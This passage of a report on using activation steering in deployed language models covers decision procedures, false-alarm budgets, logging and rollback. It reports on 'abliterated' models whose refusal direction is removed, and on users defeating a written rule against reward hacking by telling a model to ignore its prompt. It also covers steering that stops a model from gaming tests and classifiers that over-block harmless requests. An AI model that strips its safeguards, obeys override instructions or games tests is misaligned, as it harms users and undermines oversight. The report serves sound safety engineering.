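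Other public uses of steering, such as Golden Gate Claude, have been demonstrations. The financial software company Ramp also built a tool that lets people steer a model towards concepts of their choice. Ramp first chose low, medium and strong settings using the concept "Ramp" and reused them for every other concept, which didn't work well. The first model it used, Qwen 2.5 7B, sometimes switched to Chinese mid-answer. ZenML's *Building an Interpretability Playground with Activation Steering* (2026) reports that Ramp then moved to Gemma 3 27B and tested 1,280 configurations.

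No developer appears to have announced that it uses directional ablation or capping in a live product, but ablation is common in models that people download. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues counted more than 9,000 models on the sharing platform Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has removed the refusal direction from their weights. Individuals uploaded most of them, and some have millions of downloads. Their popularity shows that ablated models are usable, but not that they meet the standards of a commercial service.

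### Would something simpler work?

A developer should first compare steering with a written prompt. *AxBench* tested how well different methods could bring each of 500 concepts into answers to everyday instructions. A language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them made it zero.

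| Method | Average overall score |
|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained to detect and steer | 0.543 |
| Added vector made by subtracting averages | 0.239 |
| Added sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 |

Prompting did better in the larger model, scoring about 1.07 in Gemma-2-9B and 0.71 in Gemma-2-2B. ReFT-r1 came close to prompting only in the smaller model.

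Jørgensen and Hansen argue that the result for sparse autoencoders was too pessimistic because the features had poor labels. They matched features to the tags on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and chose a separate strength for each feature. With these labels, steering scored about as well as the original LoRA result on several sets of topics. Prompting still did better, and its score also rose, probably because the new labels were simpler. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with features as "controlled damage" and consider it less useful in production than in research.

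Both studies measured how well a method adds a topic to an answer, not how well it prevents harmful behaviour that a user is trying to cause. A user can tell a model to ignore its prompt, and in tests by Meek and colleagues this largely defeated a written rule against reward hacking. Lee and colleagues found that conditional steering restricted a model to one subject better than a prompt did in most of the categories they compared. The case for steering is therefore stronger when users may try to override the instructions.

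Fine-tuning can make a change in behavior depend on the input, and it needs no extra software when the model runs. But a developer can't switch it off for one request or adjust its strength as easily as with a steering vector, and each revision requires more training and testing.

For refusals, an alternative is to use the gate's detector to block the request without editing any activations. Without a gate, the refusal vector made Qwen 1.5 1.8B refuse almost everything, so CAST's gate almost entirely determined which requests the model refused. A fixed refusal message triggered by the same gate would have had nearly the same effect. The message would also be predictable and couldn't turn into nonsense.

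Blocking makes false alarms visible but doesn't reduce their number. Anthropic still accepts some in Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) says that the model's cybersecurity classifiers will still block some harmless requests, though fewer than Fable 5's did at launch. Passing a flagged request to a second classifier, a weaker model or a human reviewer can make each false alarm less disruptive, because the user may still get a useful answer.

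Steering is more useful when the right response isn't a refusal. If a developer wants to keep a model in character through a long conversation, or stop it from gaming a test during hours of programming, blocking the model's output would lose the work. An edit that changes the behaviour and lets the task continue may then be worth its side effects.

### A decision procedure

The developer should first estimate the base rate and decide how many wrong interventions one correct intervention is worth. These two numbers set the false-alarm budget. With CAST's benefit of 449 extra refusals per 1,000 harmful requests, a base rate of 1 in 1,000, and a limit of 10 wrong refusals per correct one, the intervention may cause refusals on at most

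10 × 449 / 999,000 = 0.45%

of harmless requests. CAST's 2.2% is about five times too high. Showing that a gate stays within 0.45% would take at least 666 independent harmless examples, even if the gate fired on none of them.

The developer can then work through these steps:

1. Try a prompt, a filter on the output, and a detector that blocks or escalates. If one of them meets the target within the budget, use it and leave the activations alone.
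2. Test the edit without a gate on ordinary traffic, benign neighbours and other safety behaviours. Leaving it on for every request is defensible if the upper ends of the confidence intervals for all the losses are within budget. This is most likely when the target is something every answer should have, such as a particular tone, or when a cap or floor has a threshold outside the normal range of the product's own traffic.
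3. If the ungated edit does too much damage, add a gate. Set its threshold from live harmless traffic, with separate checks for long prompts, each main language and each type of customer. Use the gate only if it still catches enough of the target at that threshold.
4. Run the gate on live traffic with the edit switched off, and read a sample of the requests on which it fires. If the false-alarm rate is acceptable, switch the edit on for a small share of traffic before extending it.
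5. If the gate catches too little within the budget, or there are too few examples to set a threshold, don't intervene. The same applies if the edit weakens another safeguard and the developer can't repair it.

The procedure applies again whenever the strength changes, even if the vector stays the same. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steered a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. Hewitt designed the vector to do this, and ordinary vectors may rarely behave this way, but the result shows that halving the strength does not necessarily halve the effect.

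### What to log

For each request, the system should record the detector's score, whether the gate fired, the strength of the edit and the version of every component, including the model, vector, threshold and system prompt. For a cap, floor or graded gate, it should also record how far the activations moved and on how many tokens. Recording prompt length, language and product area makes it possible to find groups of requests with unusually many false alarms.

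These records don't show whether the edit made the answers worse. To check, the developer should regularly take a random sample of requests, generate a second answer to each with the edit switched off, and compare the two answers for quality, refusals and collapse. Users should not see the second answer. The comparison should use full written answers, not multiple-choice questions.

Someone also needs to read a sample of the requests that did and didn't trigger the gate. Random sampling finds few misses because only about one request in 1,000 is harmful. Taking extra samples from just below the threshold finds more, but the developer then needs to correct for the oversampling when estimating how many harmful requests the gate misses. Stored conversations can contain sensitive information, so the developer should limit who can read them and how long it keeps them.

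### When to switch it off

The developer should choose the limits for switching the edit off before launch, when nobody is yet under pressure to keep it running. These events should trigger a rollback:

- The false-alarm rate in the labelled sample, or in any large group of users, exceeds its budget.
- Steered answers collapse, fail to finish or lose comparisons with unsteered answers more often than testing allowed.
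- The model starts to comply with harmful requests from a fixed set that it previously refused.
- The model, system prompt or serving software changes before the developer has repeated the tests.

A sudden rise in the gate's firing rate should also prompt an immediate check. In the bell-curve example with a threshold of 3.09, the gate fires about 1,460 times per million requests, and chance alone would usually change that by less than 80. A jump to 1,800 could come from a wave of attacks or a new kind of harmless request, and the developer can tell which only by reading some of the flagged requests. A fall in the rate should prompt the same check, because an absence of false alarms can also mean that the gate has stopped working.

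Rolling back the edit must not leave users less safe, so if it was the main protection against a serious harm, the developer needs a tested replacement ready, such as a detector that blocks the same requests or passes them to a less capable model. Switching off an edit that runs separately from the weights takes moments, but to undo one folded into the weights, the developer has to keep the original model available and be able to move traffic back to it.
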